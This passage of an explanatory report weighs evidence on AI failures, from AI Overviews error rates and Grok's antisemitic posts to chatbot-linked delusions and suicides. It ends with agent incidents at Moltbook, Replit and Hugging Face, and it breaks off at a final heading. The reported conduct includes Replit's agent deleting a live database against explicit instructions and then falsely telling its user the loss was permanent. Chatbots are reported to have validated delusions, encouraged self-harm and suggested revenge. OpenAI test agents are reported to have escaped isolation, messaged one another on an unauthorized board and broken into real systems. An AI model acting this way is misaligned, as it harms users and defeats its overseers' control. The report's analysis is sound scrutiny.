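Google also said that a very large number of the screenshots were fakes, including some that showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. It encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. Doing so could confirm that an answer was real, but not that it was fake. By then Google had removed some overviews and restricted the kinds of searches that produce them, so many genuine errors would not have reappeared either. Google's denial is plausible, because screenshots are easy to edit and the company admitted to other embarrassing answers, but only Google had the records needed to tell a deleted answer from an invented one, and it did not publish them.

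Google gave one failure rate, saying it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. The numerator includes only answers that were harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, so it would exclude an answer that merely gave a wrong date. Google mentioned the figure while describing how it monitors feedback and outside reports. If it found the violations mainly in this way, the numerator also leaves out bad answers that nobody reported.

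The denominator is also unusual. It counts each unique query once, no matter how many people type it, so Google's figure is compatible with very different rates per search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overviews appeared on 70 million unique queries, that people searched these 700 million times in total, and that ten of the queries produced violations. The rate per unique query is 1 in 7 million. The rate per search is 1 in 70 million if people searched each of the ten only once, but about 1 in 700 if a million people searched one of them.

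### Later tests of AI answers

Google said in 2024 that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it had long shown above its results, but it did not publish accuracy figures for either. Outside researchers have since run several tests, all after the viral screenshots and Google's repairs, so they can't establish how often the original version was wrong.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest test of AI answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's Gemini, but did not test Google's AI Overviews. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had a significant problem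 in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of the next-worst assistant.

These figures should be read with some caution. The assistants all answered the same 30 questions, and the share of answers with problems other than sourcing ranged from 9% on the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, so a different 30 questions could have given a quite different total. The prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which most users don't do. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences, and their own journalists graded the answers. The comparison over time is more convincing because it involved only the BBC, where the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing.

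In one example, when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a comedy segment from French public radio as a factual source. The viral 2024 posts about eating rocks had shown a different Google product making the same kind of error, treating comedy as fact. Journalists were still finding it a year later.

The New York Times commissioned a test of AI Overviews from the AI company Oumi. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how the company submitted questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. About 91% of the overviews Oumi assessed in early 2026 contained the right answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the passages they cited. The analysis covered 1,609 of more than 4,000 questions, because Oumi kept only overviews whose cited passages it could find. The excluded overviews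 may have been better or worse. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the supposedly correct answers were wrong.

Google's objection to the SimpleQA questions is strongest against the claim, in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would mean 51 million wrong answers. But this assumes that every search produces an overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches and got an overview for 13.7% of them. At that rate, the estimate falls to about 7 million an hour. It still assumes that ordinary searches are as difficult as SimpleQA questions, and the 13.7% comes from trending searches, which aren't a random sample.

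Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages that Google cited. The pages did not support 11% of the claims, usually because they did not mention the matter at all. The study did not measure whether the overviews were true. Oumi found a much higher figure, about a third, partly because it compared each claim only with the passages that Google had highlighted, whereas Xu and colleagues searched the full pages.

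Health questions gave the most worrying results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 questions for which physicians had already written grading criteria, and received overviews for 96.4% of them. For some questions, the physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims that an answer might contain, and 22.2% of the overviews on those questions contained at least one. An AI model graded the overviews, although it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. The questions were also longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words.

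| Test | What counted as a failure | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Violation of content policies | Unique queries with an overview | Under 1 in 7 million |
| Webb | Wrong answer to the question | Overviews on difficult factual questions | 9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claim that the cited pages did not support | Claims in overviews on trending searches | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had anticipated | Overviews on health questions with such a claim listed | 22.2% |

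These rates count different things, but they show that Google's figure was a poor guide to how often people get bad information. The errors were mostly too dull to go viral. The Times found, for example, that an overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. A user who saw that answer would have had no reason to doubt it or post a screenshot.

The faked advice about smoking while pregnant also drew attention to a topic on which real overviews have problems. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined the results of 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. According to Agnoli and colleagues' summary of the audit, the vast majority of the overviews left out basic medical safeguards, a failure that is hard to show in a striking screenshot.

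### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies for hours. The replies praised Hitler, called Grok "MechaHitler," and included detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's home and assaulting him, Jewish Insider reported. They appeared on Grok's own public account, where anyone could look them up, so faked screenshots were much less of a concern than they had been with Google. Members of Congress quoted the posts in a letter to Musk two days later, and xAI never disputed that they were real.

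The cause was much harder to establish. Grok told one user that Musk's "recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters." News stories repeated this, but a chatbot generates explanations of its behavior the same way it generates any other reply, and nothing suggests that Grok had access to xAI's engineering records. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) pointed to a better clue, which was that xAI had updated Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The timing fit, but outsiders could not remove that instruction and see whether the posts stopped.

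Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of what went wrong. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the code that feeds posts to Grok accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI's engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behavior changed, and blamed three passages. These told Grok to speak bluntly and not fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, the passages led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of refusing to respond.

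This explanation is specific and plausible, and outsiders could not have produced it, but it is probably incomplete. An ablation can show that the posts would not have appeared without certain instructions. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler, though, so that material must have come from elsewhere. Some of it came from the users Grok was answering, but Engadget notes that Grok sometimes made Nazi references unprompted.

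xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told lawmakers in August that the problem was "a bug, plain and simple" and that the underlying model was unaffected. But News From The States reported that Musk had written, after hours of attempts to fix the problem through the system prompt, that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level." The two statements are compatible if the old instructions triggered the behavior and the model's training supplied its content. Still, only Lim's suggests that xAI solved the problem by deleting the instructions.

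Soon afterward, a newer model, Grok 4, gave "MechaHitler" as its surname when a user asked. According to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, xAI explained that the model has no surname, so it searched the web and found the viral meme about the earlier incident. If so, publicity about the first failure caused the second, and it would be wrong to count the two outputs as repeated evidence of one fault.

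### What users could establish without the company

Users can show on their own that a chatbot produced an output if it appeared in public or other people can reproduce it. When strangers ask the same question and get the same bad answer, the first screenshot was probably genuine and the failure probably wasn't a fluke. People usually have only a short time to check, because the company changes the product soon after the complaint spreads. If enough users notice a sudden change, they can sometimes also tell when a problem began, as they did with ChatGPT.

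Users are much better at noticing chatbot failures than at finding their causes. ChatGPT's users could not have known about the new reward signal. Outsiders blamed Grok's posts on some of its public instructions, but xAI identified different ones. Google's case was easier because an overview links to its sources, so users could trace the advice about rocks to a satirical article. But they still could not see why the system had failed to filter the article out.

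The number of people who saw each of the three failures remains unknown. ChatGPT conversations are private, so measuring this would require logs. Outsiders could in principle have counted Grok's public posts, but xAI was removing the worst of them by that evening. xAI disclosed how long the faulty update was active, but the explanation that Engadget quotes does not say how many offensive posts there were or how many people read them.

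### Post-mortems as evidence

A company that writes its own post-mortem chooses which records to consult, where to begin the account and what to leave out, and some of its statements deserve more trust than others. OpenAI admitted that it had launched the update despite its testers' doubts. This made the company look careless, so OpenAI had little reason to invent it. Google's claim that certain overviews never appeared and xAI's claim that its model was unaffected each helped the company that made it, and outsiders could check neither.

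The Times investigation provides a rare check on one of these accounts. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Both claims could be literally true if the team never recorded its concern in a formal review. Even so, the post-mortem makes the warning OpenAI received seem vaguer than it was.

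OpenAI's account also began with the April update. But according to the Times, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had, and Altman had asked colleagues to investigate. Employees also said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version daily, a measure that had become important to the company. The post-mortem mentioned "usage patterns" only in a general description of OpenAI's tests. Some of the employees spoke anonymously and may have had grievances, but several agreed on the main points.

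A company can also present a repeated failure as a series of unrelated accidents. In May 2025, two months before the Hitler posts, Grok produced Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised new checks to stop anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. After the July posts, lawmakers wrote to xAI to ask what those checks were and whether tests before either update had revealed any warning signs (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator John Hickenlooper's office). Lim told House members that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before it updates Grok. Either the July change bypassed those evaluations or they failed to catch the problem.

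After the July incident, xAI published Grok's new system prompt, so outsiders can read the instructions that replaced the faulty ones. To repeat the company's ablations, they would also need the deleted instructions, the code that reactivated them, and the version of the model that was running on July 8.

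## How often chatbots are involved in delusions and suicidal crises

After the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, users reported that the chatbot had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and had endorsed conspiracy theories, as Dai and colleagues recount. That spring, people on Reddit also described partners and relatives who had come to believe that ChatGPT was conscious or was revealing cosmic truths to them. Journalists investigated such cases, bereaved families sued, and doctors wrote up individual patients. Estimates of how often these crises happen came later, from companies' logs and hospitals' records.

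News stories called the problem "AI psychosis." Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve hallucinations, disorganized thinking and delusions, which are beliefs that contrary evidence does not change. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, points out that AI psychosis is not an established diagnosis. The term covers cases in which psychotic symptoms began or got worse while someone was using a chatbot, and leaves open whether the chatbot contributed.

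### The first stories and lawsuits

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) summarizes several cases that The New York Times reported in 2025. A 29-year-old mother of two came to believe that ChatGPT could put her in touch with other dimensions. A 35-year-old man already diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia became obsessed with an AI character called Juliet and decided that OpenAI executives had killed her. He later attacked police with a knife, and they killed him. Other people, with no history of mental illness, became convinced that they had extraordinary knowledge or abilities.

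Where reporters had seen the chat logs, these stories established that a chatbot could affirm a delusion over a long conversation instead of questioning it. They could not show how often this happened, because nobody had counted the people who discussed similar beliefs with a chatbot and came to no harm. They were also weak evidence that the chatbot was the cause. The man who attacked the police already had two serious diagnoses. People with psychosis have also worked the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1919 work on patients who believed in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to their beds.

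Two teenagers' suicides drew the most coverage. Sewell Setzer III, 14, had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and Adam Raine, 16, had used ChatGPT. Both families sued. Moore and colleagues report that two legal organizations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging addiction, delusions and suicide, and that 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers the next month to demand safeguards. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. Landymore's *Public Horrified as OpenAI Pushes "Child After Child Into the Grave"* (2026) reports that a July 2026 lawsuit alleged ChatGPT had encouraged a young mother's suicide.

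A lawsuit can produce better evidence than a news story, because the plaintiffs can demand the company's records and question its staff under oath. But a complaint quotes the messages the plaintiffs' lawyers chose, and its allegations are unproven. Even a verdict against OpenAI would cover only what happened to one person, so it would not show how many others were at risk.

### Case reports and a support group's collection

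Doctors can examine a patient, take a history and look for other causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot on her phone, beginning three months earlier. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.

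The timing and content of those messages make it plausible that the chatbot shaped her delusions. But she also had a low fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of cold symptoms, and she had not slept at all. Her doctors investigated physical causes extensively. In another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. A news story about either patient could easily have left out the fever or the drugs.

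The largest collection of individual accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports that the group received between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described deaths by suicide.

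Even clinicians found these accounts hard to classify. Pairs of them gave the same answer about delusions for 71% of the reports, and their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement). The questions on the group's form also affected the results. A past psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of the reports that people wrote about themselves but in only 9% of those from relatives, partners and friends. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about past diagnoses, so the 9% is probably a poor measure of how many patients had one. It did ask about isolation, which may help explain why isolation was 54 percentage points more common in their reports.

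Fewer than half of the reports included a date. In those that did, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. This timing fits the sycophantic update, but it also fits growing use of chatbots and news coverage in those months that gave people a name for what they had been through. Morrin and colleagues describe their work as "signal detection," meaning that it identifies a possible problem without estimating its prevalence or cause.

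### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) gave the first estimates from a company of this size. It estimated that, of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group.

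OpenAI used an automated system to find these conversations and warned that such a system must tolerate some false alarms to catch most real cases. Because these conditions are so rare, false alarms can make up a large part of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500 would give an estimate of 700 per million, or 0.07%. It would wrongly flag only about one in 3,300 people without symptoms, but they would make up 43% of everyone it flagged. OpenAI did not publish its system's error rates, so the true share could be higher or lower than 0.07%.

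OpenAI also did not publish how often clinicians agreed that a user showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. The 71–77% agreement it did report was among psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of its models' responses and judged whether each was desirable. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 71% is only moderately reassuring even as a measure of agreement about the responses.

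The estimates also don't show how ChatGPT responded to the flagged users. On more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI scored 91% of its new model's responses as acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to make a model fail, so the remaining 9% can't be applied to real users. In 2026, Transluce, an AI research organization, independently tested 77 versions of leading models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes had trouble when suicide came up in creative writing or roleplay. These tests don't measure how many users are in crisis.

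### From a percentage to a number of people

About 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in October 2025, so 0.07% is 560,000 people. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculated this figure and described it as users "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help." But OpenAI had counted people who showed possible signs of an emergency, whether or not they were asking for help.

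The result depends heavily on what the 0.07% is a percentage of. The table uses an illustrative figure of ten conversations per user per week.

| If 0.07% is the share of | And the cases are | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Users in one week | One per person | 560,000 in a week |
| Users in each week of a year | The same people every week | 560,000 in a year |
| Users in each week of a year | Different people every week | 29 million in a year |
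| Conversations in one week | One per affected person | 5.6 million in a week |
| Conversations in one week | All ten conversations of each affected person | 560,000 in a week |

OpenAI's estimate covers users in one week, so 560,000 is the right weekly figure. The yearly figure must be between 560,000 and 29 million, depending on how many of the same people are flagged week after week, which OpenAI has not said. The total would be closer to the lower end if users had long illnesses, and closer to the upper end if they had brief crises.

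OpenAI also reported that 0.01% of messages contained indicators of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, 0.01% is 1.8 million messages, or about three for each flagged user. Quoting the share of messages instead of the share of users can make the problem look seven times smaller, although both figures come from the same data. The two suicide figures are even harder to compare, because only the one for messages includes implicit indicators.

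### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two other institutions, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave users "disempowered," meaning that they held false beliefs about reality, or made judgments or took actions that did not reflect their own values. To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations. One filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

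About 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to tell users that ordinary events were proof of a conspiracy against them. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user's view of reality had actually been distorted, such as the user having acted on a false belief. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

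The 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who seemed unwell, regardless of how ChatGPT responded, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. Their count can therefore include users who believed something Claude invented but weren't psychotic.

The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That standard is lenient for estimating severe cases, because it counts a "moderate" from a person and a "severe" from the model as agreement. The researchers think their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, since a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. They also looked at each conversation in isolation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users tend to drift into delusion or crisis over days or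 weeks, and this method could miss someone whose chats each look only mildly worrying.

To convey the scale, Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day with severe potential for distortion. They applied Claude's rate to a different model with different users, and their figure is for conversations, not people.

The definition of a relevant conversation can matter even more than the unit. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, suspected that published estimates differ so widely because each counts something different, and tested this on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to make public. According to epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), 0.21% of the conversations met a strict definition, which required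 a real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% met a broad one, which required only some mental health content. The broad figure may be inflated, because in a check against human judgments the automated classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations without mental health content. If the error rate was the same across the whole collection, false alarms alone could account for nearly all of the 4.90%.

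### Searches of psychiatric records

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had been hearing from worried chatbot users and their relatives since 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He and two colleagues then searched a regional psychiatric service's records on 53,974 patients from September 2022 to June 2025, and published the results in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*. They searched for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of them read every note and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The most common problems were delusions, in 11 patients, and suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in six. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for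 company or to understand their illness.

Over almost three years, the notes of 38 out of 53,974 psychiatric patients (0.07%) mentioned possible harm from chatbot use. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a national survey of young Americans, found that 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Østergaard called the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg," but he also told Healthcare in Europe that the rise in such notes was probably due in part to greater awareness among staff.

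Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee began a similar search after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care since December 2022. They found 28 (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder whose notes described a chatbot making their psychosis worse. They wrote that this "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The similar size of the numbers can't confirm those estimates, because the Vanderbilt figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users and messages in a week.

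The Vanderbilt study is more useful for its comparison groups. One was 17 psychotic patients who had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes, and the other was 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral users and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possibility is that doctors ask more about a patient's recent life, including chatbot use, when trying to explain a first episode.

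Only three of the 28 patients fit the pattern that had alarmed the public most, in which a chatbot sets off psychosis in a previously healthy person. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients. Everyone in the comparison groups also had a psychotic disorder, so the study can't show whether chatbot users become psychotic more often than other people.

### Background rates

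People in crisis use chatbots, so some crises would appear in the logs even if chatbots were harmless. Suppose that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly the worldwide average. That would be 72,000 deaths a year, or about 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT contributed to none of them. Some of those people would have discussed suicidal thoughts with it, and their families would find the conversations afterward. To show that ChatGPT raises the risk, researchers would need to find more deaths than this background rate would produce, much as vaccine-safety officials compare reported side effects with the number they would expect without the vaccine.

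Heavy users probably have a higher background rate than average. People who are suicidal often struggle to get timely support, as *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes, and a chatbot is available at any hour. In the survey of young Americans, 19% of all respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 28% of those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health.

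Buck and Maheux found a similar pattern for psychosis. They surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 and used a screening questionnaire to divide them into groups at elevated and low risk of psychosis. Nearly nine in ten people in each group had used AI chatbots, but 22% of the elevated-risk users did so several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk users. The elevated-risk users were also more likely to regard a chatbot as a therapist (46% against 22%) and to agree that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them (17% against 3%).

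These results could mean that heavy chatbot use contributes to psychotic symptoms, that people with symptoms seek out chatbots, or that something else, such as loneliness, leads to both. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations, but it shows why simply comparing heavy and light users would mislead. Among people who used chatbots several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk of psychosis, compared with 26% of everyone else. If that difference existed before they started using chatbots, researchers would find more psychosis among the heaviest users even if chatbots had no effect.

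Headlines often overstate the research they cover. Dupré's (2026) article, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, ran under a headline that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harm, but the paper it describes drew on existing research and only linked extensive use to bad outcomes.

Developers are best placed to test whether chatbots cause these crises. In an A/B test like the one OpenAI ran before the April 2025 update, a company randomly assigns users to different versions. It could also compare how often each group shows signs of a crisis. Apart from chance, the groups would have the same background rate, so the company could attribute a large enough difference to the new version without knowing how many users would have been ill anyway. None of the published estimates uses such a comparison.

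Clinicians can give advice before causation is proven. Østergaard argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His study can't show what would have happened to the 38 patients without a chatbot, but advising such patients to be careful has little downside.

### What transcripts add

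Unlike a rate, a detailed transcript can show how a chatbot might have contributed to a crisis. It preserves the order of events, so a reader can see whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea and how the chatbot responded when the user expressed doubt. Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, which contained 391,562 messages. One user, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, threatened to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her at his side if he still wanted to.

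In the logs, when users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and conversations with such messages lasted more than twice as long. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

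These percentages describe people who had already come to harm. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusions, and they had none from people who had similar conversations and stayed well. If millions of people exchange affectionate messages with chatbots and only a few become deluded, the same sequence of messages may usually be harmless. A transcript also can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. It is the strongest evidence of cause when the chatbot introduced a false belief or gave the user specific encouragement that the user then acted on.

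Moore and colleagues also provide a check on automated counts like OpenAI's. They used a language model to label every message, then read each one it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts themselves. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

Some cases are recorded almost nowhere except in the chat logs. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A search of her therapist's notes, like the one in Denmark, could not have found those thoughts.

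The public cases also came before the measurements and probably helped prompt them. On October 7, 2025, after months of news stories and the first lawsuits, an article in Psychiatric Times (2025) reported no known systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots. OpenAI published its estimates 20 days later. The company already had the conversations, and outsiders still can't check its figures against them. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. A year later, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT while facing a report that its suicide safeguards had failed to alert parents, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

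## Reconstructing a single AI agent incident from its logs

A chatbot transcript can show who first raised a dangerous idea, but investigators need more than a transcript when an AI system also acts. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, using software tools, for example to run code, change files or send messages. Other software can log each step as it happens, and investigators can use those logs to reconstruct an incident.

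Like a viral anecdote, a reconstruction often starts with a case that became famous. Investigators then examine the records of that case by a stated method. They can establish what happened, in what order, and sometimes why, but not how often such incidents happen. The quality of a reconstruction depends on the records, which differed greatly among the three best-known agent incidents of 2025 and 2026.

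### Moltbook and the missing prompts

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network where AI agents could post and people could only watch. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents appeared to found a religion, complain about their owners and plan conversations that humans couldn't read. Many took the posts as evidence that agents left alone together develop aims of their own.

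Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, looked into three of the most popular screenshots about private communication. He linked two to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist. The security company Wiz then found the site's database exposed on the internet. The database listed about 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 human owners, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was a person.

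The researcher Ning Li tried to separate what agents did by themselves from what their owners had prompted. The software behind most of the agents activated them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person had intervened. Li traced six viral storylines to the accounts that started them. Three of these accounts had posted irregularly, one had a mixed pattern, and two had posted too little to judge. None of the six storylines clearly began with an agent acting alone.

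Timing is indirect evidence, and it can mislead in both directions. An owner might have told an agent to visit the site without telling it what to write. Another might have put "you are a prophet" in an agent's standing instructions and then left it alone, making its posts look autonomous. The owners' instructions and prompts would settle how much they steered their agents, but the public saw only the posts. Nobody knows what share of the posts people wrote or steered, so the posts are poor evidence of what agents do unprompted.

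### The Replit agent's explanation of itself

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. When he asked what had happened, the agent admitted deleting the data and said that it had "panicked." It also told him that he could not restore the database, but he tried and the restoration worked.

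Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

The agent claimed that it had deleted the database, that the loss was permanent, and that it had panicked. The missing data and Masad's statement confirmed the deletion. Lemkin tested the claim that the loss was permanent and found it was false. Nobody could check the claim about panic. Like Grok's explanation of its antisemitic posts, it was just another generated reply, and the conversation that led to it included messages from an angry user. The agent could describe its commands correctly if they were still in the conversation, but it had no record of the computation that led to them, so its explanation is closer to an anecdote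 than to a log.

A log of the agent's commands would have been better evidence, because other software records each command as it runs, without relying on the model's later description. It could show which command deleted the data, whether the agent received an error message just before, and whether anything on the screen distinguished the live database from a test copy. Separating the live and test databases protects users whether the agent misread an error or ignored an instruction, but a company that wants to fix the agent itself has to know which happened.

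### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most thorough public reconstruction so far concerns a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate, and some then broke into Hugging Face's real systems.

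The first accounts were wrong about the scale. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* described a single agent. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its own records, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). But it is hard to tell from a victim's records how many agents acted, or why. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face also revised its first account to clarify that the intruders, who used a cloud company's service, had hacked only a customer's program running there, not the company itself. OpenAI had the agents' own records but had not known that the attack was under way, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

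OpenAI let three outsiders examine those records, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine of its researchers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the count of 700 with the earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

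According to the investigators' timeline, the main message board appeared late on July 8, and more than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. On July 10 one agent found a way into Hugging Face accounts. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on July 11, after others had gained deeper access. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

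### How complete the records were

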